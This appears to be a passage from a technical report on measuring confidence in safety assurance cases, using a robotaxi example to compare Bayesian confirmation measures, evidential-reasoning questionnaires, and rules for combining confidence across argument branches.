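In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve scoring methods for NASA and found three in which the assessor scores evidence without considering any claim. Waymo separately checks the status of each item of evidence, but this check doesn't show how much the item supports any claim.

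### From what was measured to what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby go from evidence to a useful claim in two steps. In their example, engineers test a program with cases written from its requirements and record how much of the code the tests exercise. The first step leads to a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, here that the tests achieved a specified level of coverage. The second leads to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for safety, here that the program contains no unreachable code. Debugging code that a programmer switched off but left in place is unreachable but hazardous, because a fault could make it run with unpredictable results.

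The second step needs a side-claim, for instance that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code that the computer runs and not on the source code that programmers write. The translation from one to the other can introduce instructions that a measurement on the source code would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim

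The vertical bar means "given". If the assessor has 0.95 confidence in the useful claim given the coverage result, and 0.9 confidence in the side-claim, the combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The measured claim normally has no factor because it is only a report of the evidence. An assessor who doubts the report can add a factor for it, and a factor of 0.98 would lower the combined confidence to about 0.84.

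Writing down both the measured claim and the useful claim can expose a bad inference. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates this with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Inferring that the fuselage needed armour most would be a mistake, because the useful claim was about survival and the measurements came only from aircraft that had survived. The correct measured claim was that the fuselage could take the most damage without the aircraft being lost. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had no holes.

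### How far the evidence moves belief

In the coverage example, the assessor simply supplied the figure of 0.95. Probability theory gives a way to work out such a figure. Let C be the useful claim and E the measured result. The assessor's confidence in C before seeing E is the prior, P(C), and the confidence afterwards is the posterior, P(C|E). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(C|E) = P(E|C) P(C) / [P(E|C) P(C) + P(E|not C) P(not C)]

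Suppose the robotaxi company claims that its cars stop in time for pedestrians at night. Earlier versions of the software did well, so the assessor starts with a prior of 0.95. The company then reports a passed test, but it ran the test in daylight with a dummy in a bright coat. Software that stops in time at night would pass such a test 99% of the time, and software that doesn't would still pass 90% of the time. The posterior is 0.99 × 0.95 / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 0.954. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, even though the high posterior makes the claim look well supported.

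To judge the test itself, the assessor can use a confirmation measure, which shows how strongly evidence supports a claim, separately from how probable the claim is. One comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking during the Second World War:

Good's measure = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

The log likelihood ratio is zero if the result is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative if the result counts against the claim. For the daylight test, it is log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.04 in base 10. A night test with a dummy in dark clothes would distinguish good software from bad much better. For example, good software might pass it 95% of the time and bad software only 10%.

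| Test passed | Chance of passing if claim is true | Chance of passing if claim is false | Good's measure | Posterior from prior of 0.95 | Posterior from prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, bright coat | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.954 | 0.52 |
| Night, dark clothes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.994 | 0.90 |

The last column shows how little the daylight test would tell an assessor who began with an open mind.

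Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a disease that affects 1% of people. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Good's measure for a positive result is log(1/0.1) = 1, slightly better than the night test, but the probability that the person is ill is only about 9%. They report that people asked for this probability answer 85% on average, and suggest that people may be judging the strength of the evidence instead. An assessor who confuses the two will overrate an improbable claim after one impressive test.

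An assessor needs both a confirmation measure and the posterior probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to decide whether evidence is good enough to accept, and use the posterior as the confidence they pass up to higher-level claims.

A high prior can be legitimate. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an airliner, for which the critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another n. Testing alone would therefore need about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. If assessors are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same n hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Much of the confidence in future operation then comes from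 the prior, so the case should set out the grounds for that prior. In the robotaxi example, the case should present the results from earlier software versions as evidence and argue that they still apply to the new version.

The score also depends on which confirmation measure the assessor uses. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed log [P(C|E) / P(C)], which compares the posterior with the prior. For assessors who prefer words, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "neutral" stands for 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99. A move from neutral to confident scores log(0.9/0.5), about 0.26, on Keynes's measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But even a move from neutral to complete certainty would score only log(1/0.5), about 0.30. On Good's measure, the move from neutral to confident scores 0.95, nearly as much as the night test. A threshold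 such as "at least 0.5" therefore means little unless the assessor says which measure it applies to.

The same mathematics helps to choose what to test next. If E₁ is the evidence already accepted and E₂ is a new result, then:

P(C|E₁ and E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone, but not if C were also true. A second pass in daylight is unsurprising after the first, so it adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code after successful tests.

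### Questions about people, tools and process

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) ask assessors how a piece of evidence was produced, rather than how often bad software passes a given test, which many assessors would struggle to say. The group drew on interviews with safety experts and analysed 16 checklists from aerospace, avionics, railways and defence to find out what makes experts trust evidence. Their questionnaire has two main parts. Trustworthiness covers the people, process and tools behind the evidence, the form of the document and its past use. Appropriateness covers whether this type of evidence can play the role the argument gives it, and whether this particular item does.

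For each question, the assessor gives a grade from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("absolutely") and a confidence in that grade from 0 to 1. The difference between the confidence and 1 counts as doubt, so an assessor who knows nothing about the development team doesn't have to invent an opinion. The worked example uses four questions from a Railway Safety Commission checklist to score the trustworthiness of a hazard log, the record of the dangers that a team has identified.

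| Question about the hazard log | Heading | Answer | Confidence in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone other than its developer verify it? | Independence | 4, yes | 0.8 |
| Do the records name the team's manager, so that someone can confirm independence? | Independence | 5, absolutely | 1 |
| Do records show who took part in hazard workshops, and in what role? | Competence | 3, maybe | 0.5 |
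| Is there information on the staff's competence? | Competence | 4, yes | 0.8 |

A technique called evidential reasoning combines the answers. Each question on independence has a weight of one half, so the first answer puts 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on "yes" and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. Of that 0.6, 0.5 is uncommitted only because the question has half the weight, and 0.1 is the assessor's own doubt. The second answer puts 0.5 on "absolutely" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The rule then multiplies every part of one answer by every part of the other:

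- "Yes" with uncommitted gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for "yes".
- Uncommitted with "absolutely" gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "absolutely".
- "Yes" with "absolutely" gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which the rule discards because the two grades conflict.
- Uncommitted with uncommitted gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rule discards the 0.25 that comes only from the weights and keeps 0.05 as doubt.

The remaining parts add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.55. Dividing each part by this total gives 0.364 for "yes", 0.545 for "absolutely" and 0.091 for doubt. Competence is calculated the same way, and combining the results for the two headings gives 0.099 for medium trustworthiness, 0.452 for high, 0.281 for very high and 0.168 for doubt. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these figures in a spreadsheet.

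Nair and colleagues make two errors when they turn this result into words. First, they report medium confidence in the hazard log, based on what they call the median of the distribution, 0.099. Graydon and Holloway point out that this procedure would return "medium" whatever the figures were, because it picks the middle of the five grades. The ordinary median is the grade at which the running total passes half of the assigned belief, which here is "high". Second, Nair and colleagues use the 0.099 to conclude that the assessor has "very low" confidence in the assessment. By their own definition, that confidence is the sum of the assigned beliefs, 0.832, which falls in their "very high" band. Both errors are easy to correct without changing the combination rule.

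Graydon and Holloway have a more serious objection. Suppose two safety engineers have a long record of incompetence. One writes the hazard log and the other verifies it independently. The records name their manager, show that both attended the workshops, and include plenty of information showing that they are incompetent. An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to all four questions with full confidence, and the method would rate the log's trustworthiness as very high.

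The last question could ask whether the engineers are competent instead of whether information about their competence exists. That would fix this example, and a sensible assessor who knew the engineers' history would probably object anyway. But the questions came from a real checklist, and checklists tend to ask about things an assessor can verify from a file. The questionnaire moves from the measured claim that the file contains competence records to the useful claim that the engineers are competent, without a separate judgement. Good's measure would show this gap, since an organisation may keep such records whether its staff are good or bad, and their existence would then discriminate very little. The safety experts whom Nair and colleagues surveyed mostly liked the method, but their approval can't show whether its scores are right.

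### Missing data and double counting

Engineers can look up how often a type of valve or relay fails, but Graydon and Holloway note that no comparable data exist on how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. To find out how often a night test passes bad software, someone would need results for many systems and reliable knowledge of which ones later proved unsafe. Without such records, assessors rely on expert judgement, and few experts could say with much assurance whether bad software passes 10% or 30% of the time. With a prior of 0.5, a pass in the night test gives a posterior of 0.90 if the rate is 10%, but only 0.76 if it is 30%.

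Assessors can check whether their probability judgements are consistent. The ratio P(C|E) / P(C) must equal P(E|C) / P(E), so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking for both pairs of probabilities. Suppose a test result raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. The same expert gives the result a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.7 overall, a ratio of about 1.36. At least one of the four figures must be wrong. Figures that pass this check can still be inaccurate.

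Another risk is counting the same quality more than once. The questionnaire has separate headings for staff's past knowledge, competence and experience of the field, and one engineer's long career could earn good marks under all three. Under evidential reasoning, this repetition increases belief even though the assessor has learned nothing new. If the assessor answers a single question "yes" with confidence 0.8, belief in "yes" is 0.8. If the checklist asks the same question again in different words and gets the same answer, belief rises to 0.64 / 0.75, or about 0.85. Extra headings also reduce the weight of the others. Independence carries half the weight when competence is the only other heading, but a quarter when competence is split into three headings.

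An assessor using Bayes' rule can make this mistake too. Suppose the night test appears in two reports and the assessor treats them as separate tests. Confidence then rises from a prior of 0.5 to 0.99, although the single test justifies only 0.90. Once the assessor has accepted the first report, the second report's result is certain whether or not the claim is true, so the formula for choosing new evidence correctly shows that it adds nothing. But this works only if the assessor notices that both reports describe the same test.

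### Failures recorded without their type

Records from actual driving avoid some of these problems because they show directly how often the software fails. They can still mislead if they leave out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines a monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). A log may count failures without separating the two, since detailed records cost money and companies often collect data for other purposes. Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention was needless, because if the car braked and nothing happened, someone has to reconstruct what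 would have happened if it hadn't braked.

Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. The calculation then finds the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Ordinary Bayesian inference would need a complete prior, here a probability for every possible pair of false-positive and false-negative rates, and few assessors could defend one.

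In the main example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about 1.1 of every 10 billion decisions. The assessor also believes that neither type of failure has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ per decision, and wants to become 95% confident that the total failure rate is below a stated limit. As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor needs to observe the same number of decisions to reach that confidence, whether or not the log would have recorded the type of failure.

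If a single failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions and the log records its type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence in the worst case. When the log records only "a failure", the calculated number is about a thousandth of that, so the less informative log makes recovery look far easier.

The difference arises because a monitor that meets its target might make almost all its errors in one direction. Suppose needless interventions are extremely rare in such a monitor, and the one observed failure is a needless intervention. That is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet its target. An analysis that includes only the fact that a failure occurred misses this, because a monitor that meets its target is much more likely to fail in some way than to intervene needlessly.

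The gap becomes infinite if the assessor sets a minimum only for the total failure rate and not for each type. The possible priors then include one on which a good monitor never intervenes needlessly. On that prior, a single needless intervention would rule out a good monitor, so the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no amount of later success can restore it. Few engineers would hold such an extreme prior, but Salako and Muhammad argue that an assessor who wants a guaranteed worst case has to include it because the assessor's stated evidence doesn't exclude it.

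For logs that lack the detail, they propose that the assessor list every way the failures could divide between the two types, work out the worst-case confidence for each division, and take the lowest. With two failures there are three possibilities: both false positives, both false negatives, or one of each. The result is conservative, but it is still zero if the assessor has a minimum only for the total failure rate. The company would also need evidence for a minimum rate of each type, perhaps from the performance of similar monitors.

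The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into crashes per mile. They assume that the software stays the same, that analysts have correctly labelled successes and failures, and that each decision is independent of the others. The last assumption can make the monitor look more reliable than it is. In a further calculation, they allow some doubt about independence and assume that no failures occur. Worst-case confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because even an unreliable monitor can produce an unbroken run of successes during a long stretch of easy driving.

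## Which rule combines the confidence in several branches?

The assessor of the robotaxi case has a confidence of 0.9 in the driving hazards branch, 0.85 in the vehicle faults branch and 0.8 in the remote operations branch. To derive a confidence in the top claim from these figures, the assessor also has to say how the branches relate to one another and to that claim. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven formulas to these same numbers and get results from 0.55 to 0.997.

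The right formula depends on how the branches support the claim above them, which the diagram of the argument doesn't settle. Three boxes under a fourth can mean that all three claims must be true, that each is a separate reason to believe the fourth, or that each covers a different part of the problem. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that notations such as the Goal Structuring Notation leave experts to judge which meaning applies.

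### Soundness before arithmetic

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to judge the argument sound before calculating any probabilities. They count an argument as sound if its steps are deductive, the assessors accept its leaf claims as true, and no remaining defeater poses more than a negligible risk. The version they posted in March 2026 still treats these checks as primary and the probabilities as an additional tool.

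Checking soundness before combining scores matters because a formula gives a result for any numbers, including those from an unsound argument. An average of probabilities can hide an unsupported cybersecurity branch, just as an average of ratings can. An assessor who checked soundness first would send such a case back without calculating anything.

The check also allows simpler formulas, since they only have to measure how strongly to believe an argument that has already passed. But someone has to decide how much confidence is enough to accept a claim as true, and setting that threshold too low would let weak claims into the calculation.

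Some small doubts will remain after the check. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by the risk they pose, alone and together. If a single doubt poses a risk above the agreed threshold, the developer has to deal with it. Minor doubts need a limit on their number, because ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis tool might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Other doubts, such as warnings about programming style, may be negligible even in bulk. The assessor can leave the accepted doubts out of the calculation, or estimate the probability that each will do no harm and carry that figure up the tree like any other confidence.

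### When every branch has to hold

If the top claim needs all three branches, the assessor wants the probability that all three claims are true. For two claims A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If the claims are independent, learning that A is true doesn't change the confidence in B, so P(B|A) equals P(B). For three independent claims, the product rule gives 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. The rule fits the robotaxi case only if learning that the claim about the driving software is mistaken wouldn't change the assessor's confidence in the claims about brakes or remote staff. The claims wouldn't be independent if the same faulty simulator had produced evidence for two of the branches.

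Adding the doubts requires no assumption about dependence. The probability that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, and it equals that sum only if no two claims can be false together. Doubt about the top claim is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.45, and confidence is at least 0.55. This is the Fréchet lower bound for an intersection. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is 0. The probability that all three claims are true also can't exceed the probability of the least probable one, which is 0.8. Whatever the dependence, the confidence that all three hold lies between 0.55 and 0.8.

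When doubts are small and few, the product and the sum of doubts give nearly the same result. With three sub-claims and a side-claim, each held with 0.99 confidence, both give 0.96. With five sub-claims and a side-claim, each at 0.9, the product gives 0.53 and the sum of doubts gives 0.40.

A chain of conditional probabilities suits branches that each presuppose the one before. Suppose the three claims were stages of remote help: the car recognises that it is stuck, its call reaches the staff in time, and the staff give the right instructions. The assessor would estimate confidence in the second claim given the first, and in the third given the first two. With Bloomfield and Rushby's illustrative values of 0.89 and 0.95 for these two estimates, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains an argument of the same form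 about taking a dangerous AI system offline.

The chain gives more than 0.612 because its claims tend to be true together. Confidence in the second claim rises from 0.85 to 0.89 if the first is true. In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any good estimate to lie between the sum of doubts and the product, but the chain's result here is higher than both.

Assessors also need to say whether each score assumes that the earlier stages succeed. If 0.85 and 0.8 do, multiplying the scores along the chain gives exactly 0.612, without any assumption of independence.

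### Why the product is no longer the default

Bloomfield and Rushby used to offer the product and the sum of doubts as general rules. They now recommend them only for particular steps, such as the chain, or as a warning that something needs a closer look. Both rules give very low confidence for large arguments. Suppose every step has three sub-claims and a side-claim, and every leaf claim has a confidence of 0.99. The product, rounded at each level, is 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.52 after three and 0.07 after four. Under the sum of doubts, confidence reaches zero at the fourth level.

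A four-level argument of this kind has 256 leaf claims. An assessor who has a doubt of 0.01 about each should expect two or three of them to be false. The low confidence of 0.07 in the top claim is correct if that claim needs every leaf claim and the doubts are independent. An assessor who finds 0.07 absurd must believe that the leaf claims deserve more confidence than 0.99, that the doubts overlap, or that the system can be safe even if some of the claims are false.

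Bloomfield and Rushby apply the last explanation to aircraft, whose good safety record doesn't fit such low figures. Flight-control software recalculates its outputs many times a second, so a rare error may affect only a few cycles before the software corrects it. Duplicate components also mask one another's faults.

Both rules also ignore the shape of the argument and depend only on the scores at the bottom. Under DO-178C, developers of more critical aircraft software must check the code against detailed requirements, and check those against the high-level requirements. For less critical software, they can check the code directly against the high-level requirements. Two short steps may justify more confidence than one long one, but the extra evidence adds factors to the product, which lowers it if the other scores stay the same. The earlier method let assessors correct for this with an extra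 factor for the strength of each inference. Even so, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures high in the tree and recommend using them only for comparisons.

Their main objection is that an argument step can have several sub-claims for different reasons. A logical check tests whether all of them are true, whatever the reason. The new method estimates how much of the doubt about the parent claim the sub-claims remove together. Bloomfield and Rushby picture this doubt as a set of "concerns", each a possible scenario in which the parent claim is false, and choose a formula according to how the concerns removed by different sub-claims overlap.

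### Several arguments for the same claim

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of unreachable code, the developer can supplement testing with static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Testing alone gives 95% confidence, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim is in doubt only if both fail, so the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

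Multiplying the doubts in the robotaxi example gives 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003, or a confidence of 0.997. For this to be valid, the branches would have to be three separate arguments for the whole top claim, perhaps from simulation, road tests and the crash record of an identical fleet elsewhere. The actual branches don't meet this condition, since good brakes are no reason to think that the software detects pedestrians.

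Bloomfield and Rushby still require both testing and static analysis to pass the soundness check, so a developer can't offer both and let the reader pick whichever looks better. They treat the two as alternative ways to remove the same doubt only when they calculate confidence.

The product of doubts assumes that the arguments are independent. If two arguments each give 49% confidence, the rule gives a combined confidence of 74%. The true figure could be as low as 49% if both arguments remove the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they remove entirely different ones.

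When one argument removes only concerns that another has already removed, it adds nothing, and the assessor should take the maximum of their confidence scores, which is 0.9 for the robotaxi figures. This rule would fit if the second and third arguments came from reruns of some of the simulations behind the first. Bloomfield and Rushby see little other use for such redundant arguments, but the maximum is also a safe lower bound for any set of arguments that each support the whole claim. An assessor who can't defend the assumption that the arguments are independent can report 0.9 and say that the true figure may be higher.

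Herd and colleagues make a similar distinction in a different scoring system. They "fuse" several sources of support for one claim, and combine different claims with a logical "and" or "or". Their fusion rule for independent sources reduces uncertainty as support accumulates, and they use an averaging rule when the sources depend on each other. They count sources as independent if the underlying evidence doesn't overlap, which an assessor can check by tracing where each item came from.

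### Separate parts of the problem

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when each sub-claim deals with a separate part of the concerns. Each weight is the share of the total concern that belongs to that part, so the weights add up to 1. The assessor scores each sub-claim only for its own part. If half the concern about the robotaxis relates to driving hazards, 30% to vehicle faults and 20% to remote operations, the result is:

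0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.865

The summary table gives this result, but the printed expression swaps 0.85 and 0.8 and would give 0.86. With equal weights, the result is the ordinary average, 0.85.

The parts must not overlap, and together they must cover everything. An argument about two hazards therefore needs at least three parts: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both at once. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, these parts have 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. For the robotaxis, a brake fault that occurs while a car is waiting for remote help would have to be included in one of the parts or made a separate part.

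| Rule | Calculation | Result | Relation the robotaxi branches would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | All must hold; any dependence |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All must hold; independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All must hold; each presupposes the one before |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | Separate parts with equal shares of the concern |
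| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | Separate parts with unequal shares |
| Maximum | Highest of the three | 0.9 | Arguments for the same claim, one containing the others |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Independent arguments for the same claim |

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that allows for branches that matter without being essential. At each step, the user chooses NoisyAND or NoisyOR, depending on whether the parent claim requires all its sub-claims to be true or any one of them. A setting called leakage covers doubt that the sub-claims don't explain. For NoisyAND, each sub-claim also has a link weight, which is how far belief in the parent falls if that sub-claim alone is false.

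With independent branches, no leakage and every weight at 1, NoisyAND gives the product, 0.612. If a failure of remote operations would only halve belief in the top claim, its weight is 0.5 and the result rises to 0.9 × 0.85 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.69. To estimate the effort such methods take, the same analysis uses a hypothetical tool that gives each of n sub-claims a default weight of 1/n. Three weights of one third would raise the robotaxi result to about 0.86, close to the average, even though the user had chosen an "and".

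### Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim

These results leave out the side-claim that no injury can come from anything outside the three branches. Bloomfield and Rushby include it by multiplying the combined confidence in the sub-claims by the confidence in the side-claim, as they do at the level of evidence. They assume that the truth of the side-claim normally does not affect how well the evidence supports the sub-claims. Where it does, the assessor should score the sub-claims assuming the side-claim is true.

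If the assessor has 0.9 confidence that the three branches are complete, the product falls from 0.612 to 0.55 and the weighted average from 0.865 to 0.78. Neither result can exceed the confidence in this side-claim, so a company can't make up for a poor search for hazards by testing the known hazards more thoroughly.

In the unreachable code example, the side-claim is that testing and static analysis are adequately diverse and independent. With 90% confidence in this, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so adding static analysis appears to have reduced confidence, even though no result counted against the claim.

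This happens because multiplication treats the confidence as zero if the side-claim is false. But if the two methods are not independent, the assessor still has the 95% from testing. Counting both possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. Herd and colleagues' method can include this second term, since the assessor gives an opinion about the conclusion both if the premise is true and if it is false. Simple multiplication makes more sense for the completeness of a hazard list, because the argument offers no support against a hazard that nobody has listed. Even then, the result is a cautious minimum, since the unlisted hazard might be harmless.

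### What the average measures

The weighted average is the new method's most questionable rule when the parent claim says that the company has dealt with every hazard. Suppose it says that the claims about driving hazards, vehicle faults and remote operations are all true, and that the three are independent. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the claims would then be true as follows:

| Number of the three claims that are true | Possibilities out of 1,000 | Parent claim |
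|---|---|---|
| 3 | 612 | True |
| 2 | 329 | False |
| 1 | 56 | False |
| 0 | 3 | False |

The probability of the parent claim is 0.612. The average share of claims that are true is (612 × 3 + 329 × 2 + 56 × 1) / 3,000 = 0.85. Exactly one claim is false in 329 out of 1,000 cases, and the average counts each of these as two-thirds true, although the parent is false in all of them. The average is too high even without the assumption of independence, because the probability that all three claims are true can't exceed 0.8.

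The average also doesn't reflect how many branches there are. Twenty independent branches at 0.9 each average 0.9, but the probability that all twenty claims are true is only about 0.12.

If a dangerous situation is equally likely to fall under any of the three branches, the average, 0.85, is the probability that the claim about that situation is true. If the branches aren't equally likely, that probability is the weighted average. In that sense the average measures the share of concerns that the argument has removed, which can help a company see where its doubts lie. But Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the probability that it is true, and the average isn't that probability for a claim about every hazard.

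In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of software testing, three of the sub-claims are that the program passed its tests (97%), that its specification is correct (99%) and that the method for judging the tests is correct (92%). They average these to get 96% confidence that the software is correct, although the three don't divide the software into separate parts and a fault in any of them could undermine the conclusion. Multiplying them would give 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the sub-claims depend on each other in ways that averaging doesn't account for, and they use a Bayesian network to model these dependencies.

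### Putting the risk inside the claims

The robotaxi company's real top claim, that there will be fewer than one injury crash per million miles, is less demanding than "every hazard is dealt with". It could still be true if a branch claim were false but the resulting harm were small. To account for this, the company has to state how much risk each branch allows.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this for software that detects objects around a driverless car. The top claim of their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), puts an upper bound on the probability that a perception error causes a crash at a randomly chosen moment of driving. The sub-claims divide that bound among types of dangerous error, such as failing to detect a stopped car ahead. Because the types don't overlap, their bounds add up, and Salay and colleagues call the total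 a "risk budget".

The budget includes an allowance for dangerous errors that nobody has listed, which turns the side-claim about completeness into a quantity. For example, one American catalogue of crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the allowance could start from the remaining 0.6%. This assumes that driverless cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

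Within each type of error, the bounds multiply along a chain. For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues tested a detector that uses laser measurements and processes ten frames a second. Simulation and physics showed that it would have to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash. The tracking software remembers a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and braking must then stop for another five frames. The calculation has three factors:

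- The car approaches a stopped vehicle once every 500 metres, which at 40 km/h means in about 0.0022 of frames.
- In such an approach, the probability of at least 14 misses is no more than about 0.0001.
- Such a sequence of misses always causes a crash. This is deliberately pessimistic, since scattered misses may do no harm.

Multiplying the factors gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, plus the allowance for unlisted errors, which Salay and colleagues leave open. At that speed there are about 1,450 frames per mile, so the bound is equivalent to about 320 crashes per million miles, which is too high for the robotaxi company to use to support a limit of one injury crash per million miles. The actual rate could be lower, but the bound assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. As Salay and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably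 keep missing it, which would make the bound too low.

The calculation also shows that testing more crowded scenes could considerably lower the bound on dangerous misses without any change to the detector. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound, though they make up only about 4% of scenes. The detector did slightly better in them, missing the car ahead in 4.5% of frames compared with 5.2% elsewhere. But the test set had only 67 crowded frames and 1,479 others, so the allowance for sampling error raised the crowded figure to 11% and the other only to 6.7%.

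A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the template to a camera-based detector and got 1.0 × 0.23185 × 0.0022, or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. This is more than 2,000 times the earlier bound, or about three crashes every four miles. The main difference is that they used the rate of dangerous misses in single frames and treated every such miss as a crash, without calculating how often 14 misses would occur in one approach. They leave a human safety expert to judge whether the remaining allowance for risk is acceptable.

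Even when claims state levels of risk, an assessor still has to judge how confident to be in them. Salay and colleagues use 99% confidence intervals for some of the measured rates, but say that confidence still needs systematic treatment throughout the argument. The robotaxi company could divide its limit of one injury crash per million miles into 0.5 for driving hazards, 0.2 for vehicle faults, 0.2 for remote operations and 0.1 for everything else. If every branch stays within its share, the top claim must be true. If an assessor's confidences in the four bounds are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum of doubts is 0.55, so confidence in the top claim is at least 0.45. It may well be higher, since a branch that exceeds its share could be offset by another that stays far below. To guarantee 0.95 this way, the four doubts would have to total no more than 0.05, an average of 0.0125 each.

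## What changes when the branches depend on one another?

The product rule and the product of doubts both assume independence, but the branches of a real safety case often share a possible source of error. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a safety case that the developer had already issued when somebody found a piece of test equipment out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, in many parts of the tree. Work by an engineer without proper training can cast doubt on many branches in the same way.

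In the robotaxi case, a simulator that models rain badly could mislead the company about both driving hazards and vehicle faults. One reviewer may have approved the evidence for all three branches, and all three may rely on the same assumption about how fast the cars will travel.

Ignoring such links can cause a large error. For the two arguments at 49% each, the product of doubts gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the independence assumption can cause a larger error when the separate confidences are low, which is true if the error is measured in percentage points. With arguments at 95% and 90%, the rule gives 99.5%, and the true figure must be between 95% and 100%.

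However, the calculation can understate the remaining doubt by a larger factor when the arguments are strong. The worst possible doubt is about twice the calculated doubt in the first case (0.51 against 0.26) and ten times as large in the second (0.05 against 0.005). A regulator who wants very little doubt should therefore look hardest for shared weaknesses when the calculated confidence is very high.

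### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of what depends on what, together with the probabilities needed to calculate with it. Each node stands for something uncertain and has a set of possible states, such as true and false. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the state of the first. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows has only a prior probability for each state.

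Suppose the assessor draws a node for the company's simulator, with one arrow to the claim about driving hazards and another to the claim about vehicle faults. The tables might contain these figures:

| Simulator | Probability of this state | Driving-hazards claim is true | Vehicle-faults claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Inaccurate | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

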